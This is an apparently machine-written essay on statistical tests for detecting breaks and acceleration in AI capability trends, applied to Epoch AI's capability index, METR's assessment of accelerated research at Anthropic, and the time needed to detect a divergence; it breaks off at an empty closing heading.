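The analyst should fix the metric, including the version of the index, before looking at the new models. For example, LLaMA-7B has an ECI of 91.4 in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 96.0 in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026. The analyst should also fix the frontier rule, which determines which models count. The most common rule keeps every model that beat all earlier models when it was released. Other rules keep only the main releases of the largest developers, or those of one company, such as Anthropic.

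The baseline is usually a straight line, y = a + bt, fitted to the n models released before a stated date. Here t is the release date in years and y is the score, or the logarithm of a quantity that grows exponentially. For a new model released at date t*, the prediction interval is

a + bt* ± q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

The typical distance of the old models from the line is s = √(SSR/(n − 2)), where SSR is the sum of their squared residuals. In the interval formula, the 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter, and the other two terms account for uncertainty about the line, which grows with distance from the average date, t̄. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution. For a 90% interval, it is 2.35 with five old models and approaches 1.64 as the number of models grows.

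From GPT-4 in March 2023 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, five models set an ECI record. A line fitted to their scores rises 2.3 points a year and gives a 90% interval of 125.6 to 132.8 for o1-mini, which scored 136.6. Reasoning may not fully explain this apparent break, because an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, also scored above its interval six weeks later, at 134.3.

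GPT-4 is a problem for the baseline because it was so far ahead of the trend that the next record came almost a year later and beat it by only 0.3 points. Without GPT-4, the baseline rises 11.5 points a year. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet then falls inside the baseline's interval, but o1-mini is still above it.

The formula also treats the scores as exact, although GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. To allow for this, Epoch AI refits the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index, then combines the scatter around each line with the differences between the lines. Its trend for reasoning models, based on 13 records up to June 2026, gave an interval of 162.5 to 171.5 for mid-September. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, almost exactly on the trend line, so its score gave no sign of another break.

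### Known and unknown break dates

A few high scores can't show what kind of change has happened. One equation covers the main possibilities:

y = a + bt + J × (g + h(t − T))

T is the break date, and J is 0 before T and 1 afterward. A one-off jump makes g positive, a faster trend makes h positive, and both are zero if there is no break. Smooth acceleration needs a different equation, such as y = a + bt + ct², which has no break date.

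If the analyst knows T in advance, the standard tool is the Chow test, as set out by Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*. The analyst fits one line to all the models, then separate lines to those before and after T, and compares the squared residuals:

F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before − SSR_after)/k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after)/(n − 2k)]

Each line has k = 2 parameters. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter from adding the second line, and the denominator is the scatter that remains. Without a break, F should be around 1.

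The ECI data contain 18 record models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, five of them released before o1-mini. With a break at o1-mini's release, the three sums of squares are 166.7, 4.6 and 14.7, so F = 53.5, compared with a 5% threshold of 3.7. Dropping GPT-4 reduces F to 7.1, so most of the apparent strength of the evidence came from that one model, but the result is still significant at the 5% level.

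When there are too few new models to fit a second line, Zivot describes a forecast version of the test. It asks whether m new models are further from the old line than its scatter would suggest:

F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before)/m] / [SSR_before/(n_before − k)]

For a single new model, this gives the same answer as the prediction interval.

Analysts who don't know the break date can use the sup-F test. They calculate F at every candidate date, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the data, and keep the largest value. The largest of many F values tends to be high even when nothing has changed, so the test needs a higher threshold than it would for a known date. For a line whose level and slope may both change, *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives a 5% threshold of 11.72 for 2F. *Another numerical method of finding critical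 values for the Andrews stability test* (Anatolyev and Kosenok, 2009) calculates it more exactly as 11.87. If the date were known, the large-sample threshold would be 5.99.

This matters for the evidence in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI took 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two lines that had to meet at the break. It tried 5,000 break dates, and the best fit was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line scored better than a straight one on AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4), measures of fit that penalise extra parameters and on which lower is better.

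Those figures imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. If April 2024 had been chosen in advance, the threshold would have been 4.6 and the evidence would be strong. But for a date found by searching the middle 80% of the data, Anatolyev and Kosenok's threshold is 9.3, so the result only just passes.

Even that comparison is lenient. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) explains that the tables assume a large sample and explanatory variables that do not drift over time, and a time trend violates the second assumption. In Hansen's example, which uses about 200 quarters of US economic data, the sup test's p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106 when he simulated the distribution of the statistic instead of using the table. With 17 models, simulation seems essential. The analyst can simulate thousands of histories with no break, apply the same frontier rule and search to each, and count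 how often they produce an F at least as large as the real one.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models came out. This doesn't show that progress sped up before they arrived, because a fit made of two connected lines can't represent a sudden jump. The bend has to come before the jump for the steeper line to reach the new level in time. If we extend Epoch AI's September 2026 trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, they cross in about February 2024, seven months before o1-mini.

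For records with several breaks, Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review a method that Perron developed with Jushan Bai. It chooses the dates T₁ to T_m that minimise the total squared residuals when each of the m + 1 segments has its own line:

SSR = Σⱼ Σ_(t in segment j) (y_t − aⱼ − bⱼt)²

To choose the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend first testing for any breaks at all, up to a maximum of about five, and then testing whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. Looking for one break at a time from the start can fail. If progress sped up for a year and then returned to its old path, a test for a single break could miss both changes. However, 18 records are hardly enough to identify more than one or two breaks.

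These methods are weakest at the end of the record, the part forecasters care about most. Hansen describes a test for breaks there, also due to Andrews, that compares the residuals of the latest m models with those of every earlier set of m consecutive models. With 15 earlier models and three new ones, there are only 13 earlier sets, and each accounts for nearly 8 percentage points of the p-value. The test can therefore detect a break at the 5% level only if the new models deviate more than all 13 sets.

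### Epoch AI's acceleration study

Another approach is to judge each curve by how well it predicts models it has not seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, did this for four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from MATH, OTIS Mock AIME, the research-level FrontierMath, and results from the website MathArena
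- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | A separate a + bt for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a change in slope, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet if BIC prefers them | At most one bend |
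| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Slope rises at a constant rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Slope keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Slope grows by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at t₀ |

The comparison used an expanding window. Epoch AI fitted every curve to the earliest models, at least four or five of them, and predicted all the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, until it reached the end of the data. At each step, it calculated the root mean square error:

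RMSE = √(average of (actual − predicted)²)

It did this for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, with the six-month window set in advance as the main test. The first windows closed in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day. One carried each record forward until a new model beat it, and the other interpolated linearly between records.

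Epoch AI checked how much the winning curve depended on particular data by repeating the comparison without each model in turn, or without each successive tenth of the daily values. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best-performing fits. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal significance test.

The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On these metrics, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The broad result held for all four versions of the data. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each metric, so the study can't determine how fast progress is growing or whether it will keep accelerating.

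On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

The three positive results are not fully independent, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks and all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

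The reasoning split also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date. This is fair for describing the past, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming. The label also does not identify a cause, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months, and Epoch AI does not try to separate these changes.

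I would therefore treat the acceleration in these metrics as well supported, and its shape and cause as open.

### How records and release dates mislead

Standard tests assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others, but record-setting models are closely related. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models in Epoch AI's trend, including pairs such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If one model is unusually good for its date, its successors will probably be too, because they inherit its methods. A lucky discovery can then look like a lasting change in the trend. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope that remain valid whether deviations fade or persist, but these tests also need more than a dozen or so records.

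A change in how often developers release models can also look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose the best model inside the laboratories improves by a steady 10 points a year. The best public model is on average 5 points behind if developers release once a year, but only about 0.4 points behind if they release every month. In the year of the switch, the best public model's average score rises by 14.6 points instead of 10, although research has not sped up.

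This matters for the ECI, which had five records in the 18 months before o1-mini and 13 in the next 21 months. Drawing straight lines between records, as Epoch AI did in one version of its data, removes most of the effect, but it also turns 18 models into more than a thousand daily values. An analyst who ran a Chow test on those values as if they were separate observations would find breaks almost everywhere.

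With four metrics, four versions of the data and five forecasting horizons, there are 80 ways to compare the eight curves, and some curve is bound to do well in some of them by luck. Choosing the main horizon in advance, as Epoch AI did, reduces this risk. Preferring simple curves also helps, since a hyperbola and a quadratic can fit the same dozen points almost equally well and then give very different forecasts.

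### Applying the tests to efficiency

Epoch AI's metrics track capability over time, not efficiency, so they could accelerate just because developers used more computation for training or for each answer. Economists already use break tests on efficiency measures. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) applies them to US labour productivity, or output per hour worked.

For capability density, y is the base-2 logarithm of the record density, so the slope is the number of doublings a year. For training or running a model, y is the logarithm of the lowest compute, price or energy at which any model has reached a fixed score. A record is then a new low, and faster progress makes y fall more steeply.

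An analyst who has compute estimates for many models can test for a break in capability at fixed compute:

capability = a + k ln C + bt + J × (g + h(t − T))

C is training compute and k is the return to it. If g or h is positive, capability has risen faster than the old trend and the growth in compute would predict. The test should also allow k to change at T. An increase in k would mean that the new methods save more compute at larger scales. If k were held fixed, that increase could look like a jump.

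Casini and Perron note that analysing related series together can greatly improve precision, so an analyst might test for a common break in the compute needed to reach each of five scores. The gain would be smaller than the number of series suggests, because the same few models often set the records for all five.

### Expressing a jump as years of progress

A test statistic doesn't convey how large a jump is. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, converts each one into time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls progress discontinuous if it arrives far earlier than the previous trend would predict. The calculation, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is

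years ahead = (new record − old record)/(old rate per year) − years since the old record

In its example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts takes the old rate from the first and last points of the earlier trend instead of fitting a line. It also waits for two jumps in a row before assuming a faster trend has begun, a sensible guard against overreacting to one model. The result still depends heavily on the old rate. From GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ECI record rose 3.0 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini was about two years ahead of trend. Against Epoch AI's trend for all non-reasoning models, which rises 6.4 points a year, it was only about 10 months ahead.

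For an exponential trend, the formula uses doublings. Suppose that the record density is 3, and that a model with a density of 24 appears six months later. The increase is eightfold, or three doublings. At the Densing Law's rate of one doubling every 3.5 months, three doublings should take 10.5 months:

months ahead = 3 × 3.5 − 6 = 4.5

On such a steep trend, an eightfold gain is only four and a half months early, and it might fall within the prediction interval. Suppose the baseline rests on 12 record models spread evenly over 26 months, with a typical scatter of 0.7 doublings, and the last record was on the line. The 90% interval for a model six months later is then a gain of 1.7 doublings, plus or minus 1.6. The new model's gain of three doublings is inside that interval, and its density would have to exceed about 29 to count as a departure.

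AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate if it represents 10 to 100 years of earlier progress. Under the Densing Law, 10 years of progress would mean a 21-billion-fold increase in density, so months are a more useful unit here. The baseline matters as much as it did for o1-mini. If density doubles only every four to eight months, as the comparison of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models suggested, the same eightfold gain would be 6 to 18 months ahead of the trend.

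## A test case: faster progress at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

The most closely examined recent claim of a trend break concerns Anthropic, which tracks its own progress on a private version of the ECI called the AECI. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins this data to Epoch AI's public data, but few scores connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

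### One model above the line

In spring 2026, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, scored about 5.8 points above the line, and the slightly later Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 above. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead, which Anthropic considered within the error bars. Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because the frontier rule counts only record-setting models and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview.

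In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. He estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but it was only one data point, and Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and might only have been catching up. The model also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger and that Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount.

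Todd found these explanations more plausible than AI-driven research. In an informal survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure at about 1.6. Because research also needs compute, Todd calculated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain the model's score.

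### Eleven weeks inside the company

By autumn there were more models to test, and METR could see scores for some that Anthropic had not released. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

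METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measurement was the AECI, whose slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval excludes a steady trend, but it depends on METR's main method. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would hardly count as a break. The interval is also too narrow if the analysts chose October 2025 because the scores seemed to turn upward there. Epoch AI's break in April 2024 has the same problem.

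When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) He thinks the unreleased internal models rule out a single jump, and including them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders with only public scores would have found it much harder to tell a jump from a faster trend.

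### Taking out the growth in compute

Like the ECI, the AECI would rise faster if training compute grew faster, so we have to remove the contribution of compute before the result counts as evidence about efficiency.

Suppose that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Its slope is then proportional to c + s, where c is the yearly growth in the log of training compute and s is the yearly growth in the log of the efficiency gained from software. If capability speeds up by a factor R while compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Its new growth rate is R(c + s) − c, so it has sped up by a factor of

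R + (R − 1) × c/s

Cotra (2026) makes the same argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She estimates that if software doubled the overall pace, efficiency must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. With R = 2, the formula gives 3 if compute and software used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as software.

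Converting the slope ratios into annual gains shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and that software previously added a threefold gain, so that effective compute grew 12-fold a year. At 1.9 times that pace, effective compute would grow 12^1.9 ≈ 112-fold a year. Dividing by the fourfold growth in training compute leaves a 28-fold annual gain from software.

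| Estimate | Slope ratio | Implied software gain per year (previously 3×) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, lowest alternative | 1.1 | 3.8× |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 8× |
| Before the newest internal models | 1.7 | 17× |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 28× |
| METR, highest alternative | 2.9 | 340× |

A 340-fold saving in one year is hard to believe. Either the ratio of 2.9 is too high, or a point on the AECI no longer corresponds to the same multiple of compute. The second possibility would affect the other rows too, so the implied gains are best read as a rough guide.

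All of this depends on compute having kept to its earlier trend. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It was in a good position to judge, because Anthropic gave it internal data that included training compute and separate metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a passage from the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes.

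Readers can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted what METR describes as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, which are the closest thing to a direct measurement of efficiency. The public therefore has a capability trend and METR's statement that compute doesn't explain the change in it. METR took no payment for the work but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

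### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to produce such an effect. She assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. With experiment compute unchanged, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the uplift would now have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, but researchers' estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence, judging by Greenblatt's much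 lower figure for Mythos Preview.

Experiment compute may not have stayed on its old path either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing ideas. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

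In this model, a 2.5-fold speed-up in software takes 5.3 times as much labour if R&D compute doesn't change, but only 2.5 times as much if R&D compute also grows 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the growth in R&D compute is included.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because a company can run many more experiments without enlarging its final training runs. Both accounts are compatible with a real improvement in capability per unit of training compute, but they differ on whether AI or a larger research budget produced it. The answer determines how far the process could continue on a fixed supply of chips.

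### Reasoning training that arrived late

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread responding to METR's report, raises a sharper challenge. It argues that the industry-wide break that came with reasoning models in 2024 was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, even on the public ECI. If AI-driven research had added a second doubling to the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic's break may therefore have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year after the same change at OpenAI.

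Epoch AI's public scores fit this account fairly well. From GPT-5 in August 2025 until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every record holder was an OpenAI model except Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The record rose about 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and about 17 points a year from there to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The second rate is 1.3 times the first, but errors of two points in the scores could account for the difference. A slow-down at OpenAI could in principle hide a speed-up at Anthropic, but there is no sign of a second doubling across the industry.

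Pretraining loss offers a partial test. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss measured after it does not depend on later reinforcement learning. If late reasoning training fully explained the faster progress, Anthropic's loss should have kept falling at its old rate. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks the loss fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's explanation but doesn't refute it, because a larger pretraining run would also reduce the loss.

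OpenAI's loss curve shows a much clearer break, but its models' capability shows no matching one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change at that time. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes.

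### A jump with a change in slope

The AECI data are also consistent with a one-off jump combined with a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the fit allowed ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the model. On these fits, part of the apparent 1.9-fold change in slope is a change in level. A jump would make sense if Mythos Preview was much larger than earlier models. METR's statement about compute might then mean only that compute has not been growing faster overall, with Mythos Preview on the old compute trend and Opus 4.7 well below it.

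The graph has few independent points. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same pretrained models. The slope of the recent trend also depends on the product line. It is 34.8 points a year without the Mythos models and 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those two trends would soon cross, so they can't both last. Anthropic may have been distilling Mythos into its smaller models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. The error bars are also very large, and dprkay concedes that the whole pattern might be noise.

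A jump plus a moderate change in slope seems to describe progress at least as well as a clean doubling. On that description, progress is still well above the old trend, and the next few models will be more informative than another refit of the existing ones.

### Google DeepMind's contrary report

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed its score to more compute and organisational investment.

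The contrast with Anthropic is hard to interpret because the companies use different indices, and outsiders cannot fully examine either index. Google DeepMind's account also changed. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's contribution to building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

### From a slope ratio to a policy threshold

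The result of such a test matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

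The first condition requires a baseline and a slope ratio, and the second requires an attribution, so most of the problems described above also apply to the policy. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline, instead of an average rate, would make the ratio smaller.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 showed the difficulty of applying a sharp cutoff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.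 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. Anthropic could therefore act before the slope ratio was clearly above two, but its decision doesn't independently confirm that a doubling has occurred.

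## Forecasting when a divergence would be evident

If efficiency began to improve faster tomorrow, outsiders could not tell at once, because the first models on the new trend would look much like unusually efficient models on the old one. How long detection takes depends on how much steeper the trend has become, how widely models scatter around it, and how often new ones come out.

### The wait for a change in slope

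Suppose that an efficiency measure, counted in doublings, has followed a known straight line, and that its slope rises by δ doublings a year at a known date. A model released t years later lies δt above the old line on average, plus or minus an error with standard deviation σ. If eᵢ is the height of model i above the old line, the least-squares estimate of the extra slope is

δ̂ = Σtᵢeᵢ/Σtᵢ²

Its standard error is σ/√(Σtᵢ²) if the errors are independent. With r frontier releases a year, evenly spaced over T years, Σtᵢ² is about rT³/3, so the standard error is about σ√(3/(rT³)).

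A test at the one-sided 5% level signals a break when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true extra slope has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, which makes z ≈ 2.49 in all. Setting δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives

T ≈ (3(zσ/δ)²/r)^(1/3)

The evidence grows with the cube of time because more models are released while the two trend lines move apart. Doubling the extra slope or halving the scatter shortens the wait by 37%, while doubling the number of releases shortens it by only 21%.

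These estimates assume six frontier releases a year and a new slope 1.5 times the old one. Capability density that doubles every 3.5 months rises by 3.43 doublings a year, so the change in slope, δ, is 1.71 doublings a year. With an assumed scatter, σ, of 0.5 doublings, the time until the divergence would be evident, T, is about 8 months. Compute efficiency that improves threefold a year rises by only 1.58 doublings a year, so δ is 0.79. The 41-fold spread between models from the same developer corresponds to a σ of about 2.1 doublings, which makes T about 2.8 years.

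The second figure is probably too high for a test that uses only record-setting models. The 41-fold spread also includes ordinary models, and part of it comes from errors in the compute estimates. If the scatter were one doubling, the wait would be 1.7 years.

### When the assumptions fail

Both waiting times assume that the analyst knows the old trend line and the break date, that the errors are independent, and that the analyst tests only once. The table shows what happens when each assumption fails on its own.

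| Change | Density | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 2.8 years |
| A jump of unknown size comes with the new slope | 12 months | 4.4 years |
| Successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 11 months | 4.0 years |
| The break date is unknown | About 10 months | About 3.5 years |
| The analyst tests six times instead of once | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| The old line comes from 26 months of data (density) or 5 years (compute) | 11 months | 6.3 years |

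Environmental scientists have long used a closely related formula. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, found that a correlation of φ between successive measurements multiplies the time needed to detect a trend by [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3), or 1.44 when φ is 0.5. They also found that a sudden shift of unknown size, such as a change of instrument halfway through the record, multiplies it by up to 1.59. A jump of unknown size at the break date has the same effect on detecting a change in an AI trend. Henson, Beaulieu and Lampitt (2016), in *Observing climate change trends in ocean biogeochemistry*, used the formula to estimate that a climate trend takes about 14 years to detect in ocean acidity and 32 years in plankton productivity.

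The last row of the table deserves the most attention. If the old line comes from A years of data with the same release rate, and the new line starts where the old one ends, the wait becomes

T/(1 − T/A)

As A shrinks towards T, the wait grows without limit. With less than 2.8 years of earlier data, a test for a 1.5-fold acceleration in compute efficiency would never reach 80% power, however many new models came out, because the old slope would remain too uncertain. Compiling better data on old models may therefore help more than waiting for new ones.

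### One-off jumps

A jump of J doublings is simpler, because every later model carries the same signal. The wait is

T ≈ (zσ/J)²/r

A single model is enough to detect a jump, J, of at least 2.49σ, where σ is the scatter. That is a jump of about 2.4-fold for density, which has a scatter of 0.5 doublings, and about 37-fold for compute efficiency, which has a scatter of 2.1 doublings. Detecting a threefold jump in compute efficiency, equal to a year of progress on the old trend, would take 11 models, or 1.8 years at six models a year.

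These figures apply only if all the new models use the better method. If developers adopt it one after another, the average rises gradually, and the jump looks like a steeper slope until all of them use it.

### A simulated acceleration

In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues tested detection on artificial data for which they knew the true trend. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models spread over ten years, with capability rising along a line that became twice as steep at the start of 2027. They also created 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty and scored each model on a random quarter of them. Then they estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, without specifying the bend's date in advance. They declared an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a large enough factor.

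With moderate noise, it detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times it, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 that the waiting-time formula predicts. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when a quarter of them did.

The size of the acceleration hardly affected how long detection took. According to the formula, a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a twofold one, because it adds three times as much slope. Ho and colleagues call the result surprising but do not explain it.

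In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a forecaster puts the chance of a real acceleration at 20% and the method never misses one, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%. According to the waiting-time formula, reducing the false alarm rate from 38% to 5% at the same statistical power would lengthen the wait by about two thirds, from 2–3 months to 3–5 months.

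Ho and colleagues also ran the method on real models. It placed a bend in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. That is just short of their twofold threshold, so a monitor using it would have missed the clearest break in the record. Ho and colleagues describe their method as ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing, which is designed for data that arrive bit by bit, could do better.

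### From discovery to release

The waits described so far are counted from the release of the first improved model. Before that, researchers have to test a new method at small scale, include it in a large training run and prepare the resulting model for release. METR made this point in July 2026, calling acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric" because it appears only once a model has the capabilities.

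A constant lag between finishing a method and releasing it moves the public record later without changing its slope, but a changing lag can create a false break. If developers shorten the lag from six months to three over the course of a year, that year's releases contain 15 months of progress, and the trend looks 1.25 times as steep. If they hold models back longer, the trend looks flatter.

Lags can also slow progress itself. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which AI systems improve AI research and capability reaches infinity in a finite time. In the model, any fixed delay before an improvement can help with further research prevents this, although capability growth still accelerates. With the paper's illustrative parameters, the logarithm of capability would eventually grow by about 39% per delay period.

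### Writing a question that can be settled

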